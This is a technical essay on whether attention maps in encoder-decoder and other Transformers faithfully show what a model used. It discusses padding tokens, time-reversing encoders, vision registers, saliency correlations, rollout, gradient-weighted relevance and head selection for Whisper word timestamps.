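*Padding Tone* (2025) tested whether the padding affects the picture. The researchers encoded each of 500 prompts with its padding, and separately encoded a "prompt" made only of padding. They then replaced part of each prompt's encoding with vectors from the padding-only encoding. One version kept the vectors for the words and replaced those for the padding, and the other did the reverse. For each version, they generated ten pictures per prompt and measured how far these differed from the normal pictures, with values near zero meaning hardly any difference.

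Stable Diffusion 2, which uses cross-attention, did not use the padding. Pictures made from the words alone scored 0.02, and pictures made from the padding alone scored 31.09. The result was reversed for LLaMA-UNet, whose text encoder had received further training for making images. It scored 7.37 with the words alone and 0.48 with the padding alone, because its encoder had moved much of the prompt's meaning into the padding, mostly into the tokens closest to the words. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, which use joint self-attention, the padding held no information at first, but the models added some while generating the picture.

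Removing padding from the attention map would do no harm for Stable Diffusion 2, but it would discard much of the relevant content for LLaMA-UNet. The lengths of the value vectors would help to tell the two cases apart, but a long vector shows only that the padding carries something. The swap was needed to show that this was information from the prompt.

### Where, what and why

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) separate this from what the head copies. The query and key matrices determine the weights, and the value and output matrices determine what information passes from a position once it has a given weight. Changing the value and output matrices could therefore make a head pass on a noun's gender instead of its meaning without altering that head's map. Contribution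 lengths show how much the head passes on, but not which information. Elhage and colleagues studied small decoder-only models with at most two layers, but the same division holds for the matrices in a cross-attention head.

Where a head looks and what it copies may be coupled after training, even though the formula separates them. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports preliminary evidence of this coupling in an 18-layer language model. Null tokens are a clear example, since a key that attracts weight helps a head skip the source only if the value paired with it is nearly empty.

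Neither kind of information explains why the head attended to that position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, studies this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a decoder-only model. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with another "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and its heads attend to the earlier "Sally". Kamath and colleagues point out that this is not a useful explanation, because it leaves open how the model picked out that word from all the others.

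Kamath and colleagues split the query and the key into features, which are directions in the model's vectors that correspond to recognisable concepts. The score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. The largest terms showed that the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key for "Sally" in these heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead.

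In another prompt, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and its heads attended to the correct one, B. A map of those heads would be accurate but would barely help explain the choice, because the model must already have identified the correct answer for its heads to attend to it. The features showed that the heads were matching a "correct answer" signal that earlier layers had attached to 1945.

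The method explains individual scores, but a weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Finding out why a position received less weight than others still requires inspecting its terms by hand. In principle, the same decomposition should work for cross-attention, with query features from the decoder and key features from the encoder. It could show whether the decoder's query for "gentlemen" in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's model contains something like "the next word is already obvious", which their account of the end marker seems to require.

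## Does an encoder position stand for the input beneath it?

Suppose an encoder reads "The door is closed" and puts the vector for "closed" in the second position and the vector for "door" in the fourth. When the decoder is about to write "fermée", a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the second position and takes the meaning "closed" from it, which helps produce the right word. The attention map labels the second position "door", so it seems to show that the head used that word. The map would still pass the checks from the last section, because the weight is accurate and the vector the head contributes is long.

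Ordinary training doesn't require an encoder position to stand for the input beneath it. Training corrects a translation model only for the words it produces, and cross-attention can retrieve a vector from any position whose key matches the query. Whether a position stands for its input therefore depends on what the particular encoder has learned.

### An encoder that reversed time

Training can accidentally produce an encoder whose positions don't match the input beneath them. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, trained a speech recogniser on 960 hours of English. As the decoder wrote the transcript from the first word to the last, its cross-attention weights moved from the end of the recording to the beginning, because the encoder had reversed the order of the sounds. When they repeated the training with 13 different random starting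 points, the encoder reversed the recording in 12 of them, and in two of those 12 it also shuffled some segments.

The reversal began when the untrained decoder put all its attention weight on the first few encoder positions for every word. Self-attention in the encoder then gathered information from the whole recording into the first position. Later, the decoder's attention weight moved to a position near the end, and the encoder's self-attention moved information about the first word there. Information about the second word went into the position next to it, and the remaining words followed one by one.

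A residual connection normally keeps each position's own sound in place. The encoder here had 12 Conformer blocks, each with self-attention, convolution and two feed-forward steps (*Conformer*, 2020). In the tenth block, the output of self-attention had an average length of 60, against 23 for the vector it was added to. A rescaling step at the end of the block then removed what was left of the original order. Schmitt and colleagues don't expect a standard Transformer to reverse its input so easily, because its residual connections run all the way from input to output.

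The reversed models still worked, although the best of them got 6.6% of words wrong on the harder test recordings, compared with 5.8% for a model that kept the order. The reversed models also preserved the link between sound and text, since the gradients Schmitt and colleagues computed with respect to the encoder's input followed the true order of the recording. Word boundaries estimated from these gradients were off by an average of 72 milliseconds in a reversed model and 56 in a normal one.

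A backwards attention map is easy to notice in speech recognition because the words and the sounds come in the same order. In translation, a few swapped positions could be mistaken for grammatical differences in word order. Many speech recognisers are trained with an additional CTC loss, which requires the encoder's output to follow the order of the text. Schmitt and colleagues never saw a reversal in models trained this way.

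An encoder can also learn to move all its information to different positions. Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Aligner-Encoders*, removed cross-attention from a speech recogniser and had the decoder read the encoder's positions in order, producing one token from each. The encoder therefore had to move information about the twelfth token's sound, for example, into the twelfth position, which in one of their models lies over the first half-second of the recording. It learned to do this mostly in a single self-attention layer, and the recogniser was nearly as accurate as the best conventional ones.

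However, the rearrangement is hard to get right. In *Scaffolding Self-Transduction with Alignment Attention Mask for Aligner-Encoder ASR*, Lee and Mimura (2026) found that such a model got 2.5% of words wrong on recordings under 11 seconds and 11.7% on those over 17 seconds. When they restricted some heads to the correct stretch of sound for each token, the error on long recordings fell to 1.3%. An ordinary encoder doesn't need to rearrange the sound this way, because cross-attention can find it where it is.

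### How context spreads

Most encoders keep information roughly in place but also blend it across positions, which researchers call context mixing. In a recurrent encoder, any vector can contain information from the whole sentence. Convolution mixes neighbouring cells. A 3-by-3 filter extends a cell's reach by one cell on every side, so after ten such layers a cell can depend on a square of 21 by 21 cells. Self-attention can bring in information from any position in a single step.

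DETR's encoder vectors have been through convolution and self-attention, so the vector for the cell over a dog's ear may carry information about the outline of the whole dog, or about the leash from the earlier example. Carion and colleagues guess that the encoder has already separated the objects. That would require this kind of mixing, because a vector can't encode which object its cell belongs to without information from outside that cell.

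*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) measured mixing in BERT, which has 12 self-attention layers. The paper used gradients to estimate how strongly each position's vector responds to each input token, expressed as a share of the total. The median share for the token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would have given each about 1.7%. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest share in 30% of positions.

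Even so, most vectors could still be traced to their own tokens. Brunner and colleagues trained a simple linear conversion from the final vectors back to the input vectors, and the closest match within the input was the right token 93% of the time. A vector can evidently show which word it belongs to while most of what affects it comes from other words. The mixing was also mostly local, so a map of BERT's last layer would be more trustworthy if it highlighted phrases instead of single words. (The shares themselves are rough, because they come from gradients.)

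Mixing also depends on whether the model has another way to get the information. In French, "livre" and "livres" sound the same, so a listener relies on the word before, "le" or "les", to know which one to write. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, collected 1,000 recordings containing homophones like these. The encoder positions over the ambiguous word took in a lot from the word before it in two encoder-only recognisers, but little in three sizes of Whisper, which also has a decoder.

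Silencing "les" in the recording hardly changed Whisper's confidence in "livres", but blanking it out in the prefix lowered that confidence sharply. The decoder gets the plural from the text it has already written, so there is less need for the encoder to carry it over. This supports the second premise in models like Whisper, but not the claim that the audio determined the spelling. The larger Whisper encoders contained more information about singular and plural, so the result may not hold for bigger models.

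### Background patches that describe the whole picture

The clearest cases of positions losing their own content are in vision encoders. A vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches and adds one extra position, the class token, to hold a summary of the picture. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied Meta's image encoder DINOv2 and found that about 2% of patches, mostly in plain background areas, had vectors roughly ten times longer than the others.

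To find out what the long vectors contained, they trained simple classifiers on single patches:

| What the classifier had to identify | Ordinary patch | Patch with a long vector |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's place in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft shown | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The model of car shown | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The long vectors contained less information about their own patches and far more about the whole picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse them as storage. A bright patch of sky on an attention map can therefore mean either that the head retrieved almost nothing, as with a null token, or that it retrieved a summary of the aircraft. The experiments were on self-attention, but a decoder that applies cross-attention to such an encoder's output receives the same patch vectors.

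Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) carried out the opening thought experiment in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. They found that fewer than ten neurons in the image encoder OpenCLIP determine which patches become storage. By changing the activations of a small set of these neurons, they could move the long vectors to any patch, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. The class token's attention moved with them, so the bright spots on its maps appeared wherever the researchers had put the long vectors, regardless of what the image showed there.

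The usual remedy is to add registers, extra positions that belong to no part of the image, and let the model store its summary there. When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 with registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches. A method that uses the patch vectors to find objects then succeeded in 55.4% of pictures, up from 35.3%. With OpenCLIP, however, adding registers lowered the method's success rate slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Jiang and colleagues got similar results without retraining by moving the long vectors into one added position.

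A cleaner attention map can still leave out the positions that supply the information. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, let the class token in the last layer of DINOv2 attend only to the patches or only to the registers. In models with 21 and 86 million parameters, the patches alone gave almost the same result as the full model, but in models with 300 million and 1.1 billion they did not. For one picture in the largest model, the attention map looked clean, but the patches' contribution was almost at right angles to the full result (cosine −0.009).

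Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, looked for the cause in a large DINOv2 model without registers. The affected patches first attended heavily to the class token, with the weight peaking at 0.40 in layer 15. Their vectors grew long around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. When Ma and colleagues stopped all patches from attending to the class token, the average length of these vectors fell from 523 to 124. Ordinary background vectors averaged 49, so attending to the class token explains much of the extra length but probably not all of it.

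### Cross-attention and saliency in speech models

In 2025 a group of speech researchers tested whether cross-attention to an encoder position reflects the input beneath it. They used three encoder-decoder models with 125 million to 878 million parameters. The smallest transcribed English, and the other two transcribed and translated English and Italian. For each output token, the researchers compared the cross-attention weights with two saliency maps, one for the audio and one for the encoder's output. If context mixing in the encoder makes attention maps misleading, the weights should match the encoder-output map better than the audio map.

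They made the audio maps with a method that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, had developed. It starts from a spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each moment and frequency, and divides it into small patches of similar energy. It then hides about half the patches at random and measures how much the decoder's probabilities for the next token change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is a token's probability before the change and q its probability after:

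change = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

If the probability of "door" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and that of "floor" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the change is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The researchers hid parts of the audio and measured this change 20,000 times per recording. A point's saliency is the average change over all the runs in which it was hidden. For the second map, they hid the encoder's output vectors instead of the audio.

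Cross-attention has one weight for each slice of time and none for separate frequencies, so the researchers gave each slice the highest saliency found anywhere within it. The table shows the correlations with the attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers:

| Task | Model | With audio saliency | With encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | smallest | 0.58 | 0.75 |
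| English transcription | middle | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| English transcription | largest | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| English to Italian | middle | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| English to Italian | largest | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Italian transcription | middle | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Italian transcription | largest | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Italian to English | middle | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Italian to English | largest | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Attention maps correlated much more strongly with audio saliency when averaged over heads. In the smallest model, single heads had correlations between −0.02 and 0.52. Averaging the heads within a layer gave correlations from 0.11 in the first layer to 0.59 in the sixth and last, and averaging across all layers gave 0.58.

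In every row, the weights match the encoder's output better than they match the audio, by 0.03 to 0.18, which is expected if positions don't fully stand for the sound beneath them. The researchers attribute this difference to context mixing, but part of it may arise because only the audio maps had to be reduced from two dimensions to one. When the researchers averaged within each slice instead of taking the highest value, the correlation on a separate set of recordings fell from 0.57 to 0.46, a change as large as most of the differences in the table.

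The second column matters more for the overall argument because it compares attention with the vectors that cross-attention reads. Mixing inside the encoder therefore can't explain why the correlations don't exceed 0.75. The remaining mismatch must come from the other premises or from errors in the saliency maps.

### What a correlation of one half means

The researchers concluded that cross-attention captures only about half of the input's relevance, and 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are correlations multiplied by 100, but a correlation is not a share. Its square is a share in a limited sense, because it gives the proportion of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight line could predict from the other. Squaring the correlations gives 24% to 40% for the audio input and 27% to 57% for the encoder's output.

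The squared correlation doesn't measure captured relevance either. If three slices have saliencies of 5, 6 and 7 and attention weights of 0, ⅓ and ⅔, the correlation is 1, although the first slice has 28% of the total saliency and no weight. If six slices have saliencies of 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 and weights of ¼, ¾, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the correlation is only 0.45, although all the weight is on the only two slices with any saliency.

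Errors in the saliency maps also lower their correlation with the attention maps. If two independent runs of the saliency method on the same recording had a correlation of 0.64, even a perfect attention map could reach only about 0.8, the square root of 0.64, and an observed 0.6 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.75. Some error is inevitable because 20,000 random maskings cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of thousands of patches. The number of patches also stops increasing once a recording reaches 7.5 seconds, so longer recordings have coarser patches. The test recordings averaged about 10 seconds in English and 13 in Italian. The researchers acknowledge that the saliency maps they use as a reference are estimates.

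A deletion test avoids the correlation. The researchers scored each kind of map by how fast the smallest model's transcripts got worse, out of a best possible 100. Attention scored 41.2. The saliency maps scored 52.9 when reduced to one value per slice and 91.3 at full resolution.

The gap between 41.2 and 52.9 is evidence against attention, since both rankings had the same resolution. But most of the distance to 91.3 appears when the saliency map itself loses its frequency detail, so it reflects what any map with one value per slice must leave out. Someone needs that detail to find which sound within a second of a recording made the difference, but not to find which second a word came from.

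One reason to keep using attention maps is that they take much less computing time than saliency maps. Transcribing the test set with the smallest model and saving its attention weights took about two and a half minutes on one GPU. Computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours for that model and six to eight days for the largest. An attention map with a correlation of 0.6 is useful for rough timestamps, as long as nobody presents it as the reason the model produced a word.

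### Keeping positions tied to their inputs

One can also train the encoder so that each position keeps its own content, rather than correcting the map afterwards. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried this on text classifiers with a recurrent encoder and one layer of attention. In the ordinary version, information leaked so widely that many neutral words were each enough for a confident answer. When they put all the attention on one word at a time, the average probability of the right topic was 0.89 on news articles with two possible topics. A word that reveals nothing would give 0.5.

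One remedy was to add a penalty during training:

penalty = δ × average over positions of (distance between encoder vector and word vector)²

The number δ sets the penalty's weight. With the penalty, the average for single words fell from 0.89 to 0.62, so most words no longer revealed the answer. Tutek and Šnajder also tried three other methods: adding each word's vector to the encoder's output, concatenating the two, and training the encoder to predict masked words as well as classify.

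They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained classifiers. If every position contains the answer, shuffling should do little harm. The table gives F1, an accuracy score on a scale of 0 to 100, and the points lost after shuffling:

| Task | F1, ordinary | F1, with penalty | Loss, ordinary | Loss, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| News topics | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
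| Newsgroup topics | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| Film reviews | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| Type of anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

The penalty lowered scores by about one point on four of the five tasks and made the weights matter more on all five. Training on hidden words lowered them by up to 2.7 points with the same type of attention. Tutek and Šnajder avoid claiming that the weights are now faithful, since most of their datasets don't mark which words ought to matter. The penalty also produces a different model, whose maps can't explain the original model's decisions.

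The penalty would probably do more harm in a translator or an object detector. A classifier can often decide from a few informative words, but a translator needs the vector for "closed" to include information about "door", which the penalty discourages. The penalty may also have less effect in deeper encoders. In preliminary tests on film reviews, the loss from shuffling fell from 43.3 points to 21.3 with three recurrent layers, but an ordinary three-layer model lost only 1.4 points.

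Keeping the encoder's positions in order is much easier than keeping their content separate. Adding the CTC loss to Schmitt and colleagues' recogniser prevented the reversal. Its error rate on the harder test recordings was 5.6%, slightly better than the 5.8% of the model that kept the order without CTC. Switching off the encoder's self-attention for the first pass through the data also prevented the reversal, and it made training faster. Both methods put the attention map's bright region over roughly the right stretch of sound, but neither stops the vectors there from containing information from the rest of the recording.

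## Can one map stand for all heads and layers?

A decoder with six layers of eight heads produces 48 attention maps for every word it writes, and a published figure usually shows one of them or an average. Suppose that when the decoder writes "fermée", one head puts all its weight on "closed" and the other 47 put all theirs on the end marker. A figure of the first head highlights only "closed", while an average over all 48 gives "closed" about 2% of the weight and the end marker 98%. Both figures are accurate, but they suggest opposite conclusions, and neither shows whether the end marker is a null token. If it is, the single head is the fairer summary, because it is the only one that retrieved much.

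What a reader sees therefore depends heavily on how someone combined the maps. The simplest way is a plain average:

map = sum of the weights over all layers and heads / (layers × heads)

An average treats every head as equally important. It smooths out the quirks of single heads, and in the smallest speech recogniser from the last section it matched audio saliency better than any single head did. But it isn't dependable across models. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that averaged self-attention weights predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that need much more computation for some language models, and very inaccurately for others.

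### Attention rollout

Averaging the decoder's maps also ignores what happened in the encoder, where self-attention may have moved information about the leash into the dog's cells. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace this mixing back to the input. It averages the heads in each self-attention layer and multiplies the layers together:

rollout after layer l = ½ (weights of layer l + identity) × rollout after layer l − 1

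The identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, represents the residual connection. The factor ½ is based on the assumption that old and new content always count equally.

Suppose an encoder has one layer and two cells, one for the dog and one for the leash. The dog's cell has a self-attention weight of 0.4 on itself and 0.6 on the leash's cell, while the leash's cell has all its weight on itself. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix gives (0.7, 0.3) for the dog's row and (0, 1) for the leash's. If the decoder's cross-attention weights are 0.9 on the dog's cell and 0.1 on the leash's, the corrected map has 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for the dog and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37 for the leash, up from 0.1.

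Rollout ignores value vectors and uses only attention weights, so an attention sink can ruin it. Suppose every cell puts all its self-attention weight on the same patch of sky in each of six encoder layers. Rollout then attributes only (½)⁶, or 1.6%, of each cell's content to the cell itself and the other 98% to the sky. The map would show a bright patch of sky no matter where the decoder attended, even if the sky's value vector were almost zero.

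### Gradient-weighted relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use gradients to decide how much each head should count. For every attention weight, they compute how fast the score of the chosen class would rise if that weight rose slightly. They multiply this gradient by the weight, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads:

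A = average over heads of max(0, gradient × weight)

Here is an example with two heads and the class "dog":

| | Weight on dog | Weight on leash | Gradient, dog | Gradient, leash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 |

A plain average of the weights gives the dog and the leash 0.5 each. The products average 0.05 for the dog (0.09 and 0.01) and 0.9 for the leash (0 and 1.8). The leash gets 95% of the relevance because the score for "dog" depends almost entirely on what the second head takes from the leash.

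The gradient also discounts null tokens. An attention weight multiplies a value vector, so if that vector is close to zero, raising the weight hardly changes the score and the gradient is close to zero too. The gradient is also small for a head whose strip of the output matrix shrinks everything it retrieves. However, the method shares the weakness of gradients when a score is saturated, and it hides evidence against the class by discarding negative products.

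To combine layers, Chefer and colleagues keep three running tables. E records how much each encoder position has taken from each input position, D does the same within the decoder, and M links the decoder's positions to the input. E and D start as identity matrices and M starts at zero. Each layer then updates them with its own A:

- encoder self-attention: E ← E + A E
- decoder self-attention: D ← D + A D, and M ← M + A M
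- cross-attention: M ← M + D′ᵀ A E′

D′ and E′ are D and E rescaled so that what a position has received from others counts as much as its own original content. As with the ½ in rollout, the designers chose this equal split rather than measuring it in the model. For DETR, each row of the final M is the map for one object query.

### Head weights fitted to experiments

Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn from experiments how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, works on self-attention in decoder-only language models. It scores a piece of text with a weighted sum in which every head has its own coefficient, θ:

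score = sum over layers and heads of (θ × attention weight on the piece)

To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and ran the model 32 times on each, hiding each token with a probability of one half. Each time, they recorded the probability of the model's original answer. They converted these probabilities to log-odds, then adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the visible tokens correlated with the log-odds as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Afterwards, scoring the text behind a new answer takes less than half as long as a single run.

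In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini read a report on a football game and answered that the kicker Neil Rackers had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended to those three numbers, while two other heads attended to unrelated parts of the report. The plain average scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest, while AT2 gave its highest scores to tokens related to the answer.

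AT2 predicted the effects of removing text better than plain averaging or gradients did in all three models tested. It did about as well as a method that runs many new experiments for each answer. Training starts with equal coefficients, which amount to a plain average, so AT2's advantage over averaging shows how much information is lost by treating all heads alike. The useful heads differed from model to model. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, but in Llama-3.1-8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 they were spread more evenly.

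A head whose weights reliably fall on the important words will get a large coefficient even if later layers ignore its output. A high AT2 score is therefore evidence that removing a word would change the answer, but not that the information travelled through the highlighted head. The method also seems usable on cross-attention, provided the experiments hide parts of the input before the encoder mixes them.

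*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to image regions. In a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, the method uses each region's 1,152 attention scores to predict the effect of blocking that region. Its coefficients are fitted only on samples in which the model's final answer was correct, so they may work less well on wrong answers, which are often the ones people want explained.

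### Word timestamps in Whisper

Choosing among heads has its most practical use in speech recognition. Subtitles need a start and end time for every word, and Whisper was not trained to supply them. Its encoder produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, so software can estimate the times from the cross-attention weights. The rationale in *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which fine-tunes Whisper for this purpose, is that the weights should indicate which slices of audio were important for decoding a token.

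The software averages the maps of some heads and applies dynamic time warping, which *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) describes as finding the path through the map with the highest total attention. The path may only move forward, because words follow one another in time. Suppose the recording has four slices, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for "door" and 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 for "closed". If "door" gets the first two slices and "closed" the last two, the total is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.7. Moving the boundary one slice earlier gives 1.5, and one slice later gives 1.3, so the software puts the boundary after the second slice, at 40 milliseconds.

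This procedure always returns times in the right order, even for a head whose weights have nothing to do with the audio, so the order of the timestamps doesn't show that the underlying attention map was orderly.

OpenAI's software uses a fixed set of heads for each version of Whisper, picked because their weights tend to follow the timing of the words. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, compared this set with other choices in the medium-sized version, which has 384 heads. They counted a word as correct if its estimated end was within 50 milliseconds of the reference. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and spurious boundaries:

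| Heads used | Read sentences | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's fixed set | 41.2 | 28.5 |
| Average of the upper half of the layers | 64.0 | 47.1 |
| Best single head for each recording | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| Ten most concentrated heads, words spelled out | 80.7 | 61.9 |
| Best single head for each recording, words spelled out | 90.4 | 75.2 |

The fixed set did worse than a plain average of the upper layers, although it is meant for this task. The best head also changed from one recording to the next. With ordinary tokens, the 20 heads that were most often best included the best head for only 72% of the sentences read aloud.

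To find good heads without knowing the right answer, Yeh and colleagues ranked them by how concentrated their maps were, both along the rows (one per output token) and along the columns (one per slice of audio). The most concentrated head scored 35.2 on the read sentences and was never the most accurate one. The averaged map of the top ten heads scored 80.7, and the averaged map of all 384 scored 42.4.

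Whisper writes a common word such as "suit" as one token. For the last two rows of the table, Yeh and colleagues fed the finished transcript back to the decoder one letter at a time and used the attention weights from that second run. These maps are better for timing, but they come from a computation that did not produce the transcript. Anyone who wants to know why Whisper wrote "suit" needs the blurrier maps from the first run.

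Another approach avoids choosing heads. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, trained Whisper to write each word's start and end times as extra tokens, using 47 hours of speech with hand-marked word boundaries. On read English sentences, the trained model's word boundaries were off by 11.6 milliseconds, against 18.2 for the best published system. For comparison, Zolkepli cites a study in which four human transcribers of conversations placed word boundaries 26 milliseconds apart on average.

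### Is a head that looks right evidence about the model?

If someone searches 384 heads for one that follows the audio, its map can't then prove that the model follows the audio, because the head was chosen for that pattern. The map does show that such a head exists, which is interesting because ordinary training doesn't explicitly train any head to do this. (CrisperWhisper does train its heads' attention weights to match the correct timing.) Testing whether the head matters for the transcript would require switching it off, but Yeh and colleagues measured only timing.

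The best evidence comes from a different type of speech recogniser, which feeds encoded speech into a decoder-only language model that reads it through self-attention. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) studies these systems, concentrating on induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came after it. When these heads attended to the speech, their weight peaked on the word the model was writing for 64% to 76% of tokens. The figure was 45% to 56% for an equal number of heads selected only for putting the most weight on speech.

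The induction heads made up 33% to 40% of the heads most important for transcription in three language models, compared with 4% to 9% for random heads from the same layers. So a head that tracks the audio well is much more likely than average to affect the transcript. But at least 60% of the most important heads were not induction heads, and a figure showing only induction heads would leave them out. The results may differ for cross-attention, because its heads attend only to the audio, while heads in these language models can attend to both the audio and the text already written.

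*Calm-Whisper* (2025), which aimed to stop Whisper from inventing speech in recordings that contain none, selects heads by their effects from the start. The researchers switched off the decoder's 20 self-attention heads one at a time and counted how often the model produced text for recordings of city noise. Switching off any of eight heads made this less frequent, in one case by more than 30%, and switching off any of the other twelve made it more frequent. The heads' attention maps alone could not have separated these two groups. The same experiment on Whisper's cross-attention heads would show whether the heads that track when words are spoken also help to choose the words.

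### Maps scored as object outlines

Chefer and colleagues tested their method on DETR by treating each map as an outline of the detected object. They used the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs in which people have traced the objects. For each confident detection, they split the map into bright and dark cells with an automatic threshold and compared the bright area with the human tracing. The table gives average precision on a scale of 0 to 100:

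| Map | All | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM on the last layer | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 |

The method from Chefer and colleagues clearly scored best, but the scoring was lenient. An outline normally has to overlap the tracing by at least 50% to count, but they lowered this to 20% and left out results for small objects. They explain that at a stricter setting, the other methods were barely better than chance and their own was only two to three times better.

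The bigger problem is that the score measures how well a map outlines the object, and DETR can predict boxes and classes without attending to the whole object. Carion and colleagues had noticed that its attention falls mostly on extremities such as heads and legs. A faithful map would therefore make a poor outline, especially for a large object with a lot of interior, which may be why raw attention scored lower on large objects than on medium ones. The experiment therefore compares the plausibility of the maps, and the jump from 5.6 to 13.1 could come from a better account of what DETR used or from filling in more of the object.

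Chefer and colleagues also tested faithfulness on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. Over 10,000 questions, they removed the highest-ranked image regions first and recorded the average accuracy, so lower is better. Their method scored 51.1, raw attention 54.2 and rollout 57.2. When they removed the lowest-ranked regions first, where higher is better, the scores were 63.2, 61.3 and 58.6 respectively. The methods rank the same as on DETR, but a lead of two or three points over raw attention is far less impressive than a score more than twice as high. The test itself explains some of the smaller gap, because LXMERT can often guess the answer from the question alone.

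Rollout came last for images in both models, but it did better in a pure encoder. On a vision Transformer that classifies photographs, it scored 20.1 in the removal test, where lower is better, compared with 24.0 for raw attention and 17.3 for the gradient-weighted method. Rollout was designed for stacks of self-attention layers, so good results on an encoder don't justify using it on a decoder.

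Chefer and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones accounted for its score on DETR. Without D′ and E′ in the cross-attention step, the method still scored 11.5. Most of the improvement over raw attention therefore came from weighting the heads by gradients and adding up the layers, while correcting for the mixing of positions added less than two points. There may still have been a lot of mixing, because their correction may miss much of it and an outline score would not rise when a map highlights a leash.

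### Fused maps in five detectors

Xiang and colleagues' method, EIVE, combines cross-attention maps without using gradients. For a given object, it takes the object query whose final prediction matches best and collects that query's map from all six decoder layers. It gives more weight to layers in which the query already predicted the right class and box. For each cell, EIVE then computes an ordinary average and a geometric one, which multiplies the layers' values and takes a root. The cell's final value is the square root of the product of the two averages.

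The geometric average favours cells that stay bright in every layer. If a cell has values of 0.4 and 0.4 in two equally weighted layers, both averages are 0.4, and so is the result. If it has 0.79 and 0.01, the ordinary average is still 0.4, but the geometric one is 0.09 and the result is 0.19. This removes stray bright spots, but it would also remove a cell that the decoder used in only one layer to decide the class. The formulas have one set of weights per layer, so EIVE doesn't distinguish between heads.

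Xiang and colleagues compared EIVE with five other methods on COCO. Three of them are strong competitors: ODAM uses gradients computed for one detected object, D-RISE hides random parts of the image with 2,000 masks, and VPS searches through 50 regions of the image. The table shows how the detector's confidence in the class responded to insertion, where higher is better, and to deletion, where lower is better:

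| Detector | Insertion, EIVE | Insertion, best other | Deletion, EIVE | Deletion, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.229 | 0.238 (VPS) | 0.730 | 0.768 (ODAM) |
| Conditional DETR | 0.224 | 0.206 (VPS) | 0.297 | 0.290 (ODAM) |
| DAB-DETR | 0.055 | 0.061 (VPS) | 0.180 | 0.173 (D-RISE) |
| Deformable DETR | 0.387 | 0.310 (VPS) | 0.321 | 0.314 (VPS) |
| DINO | 0.318 | 0.281 (VPS) | 0.322 | 0.317 (VPS) |

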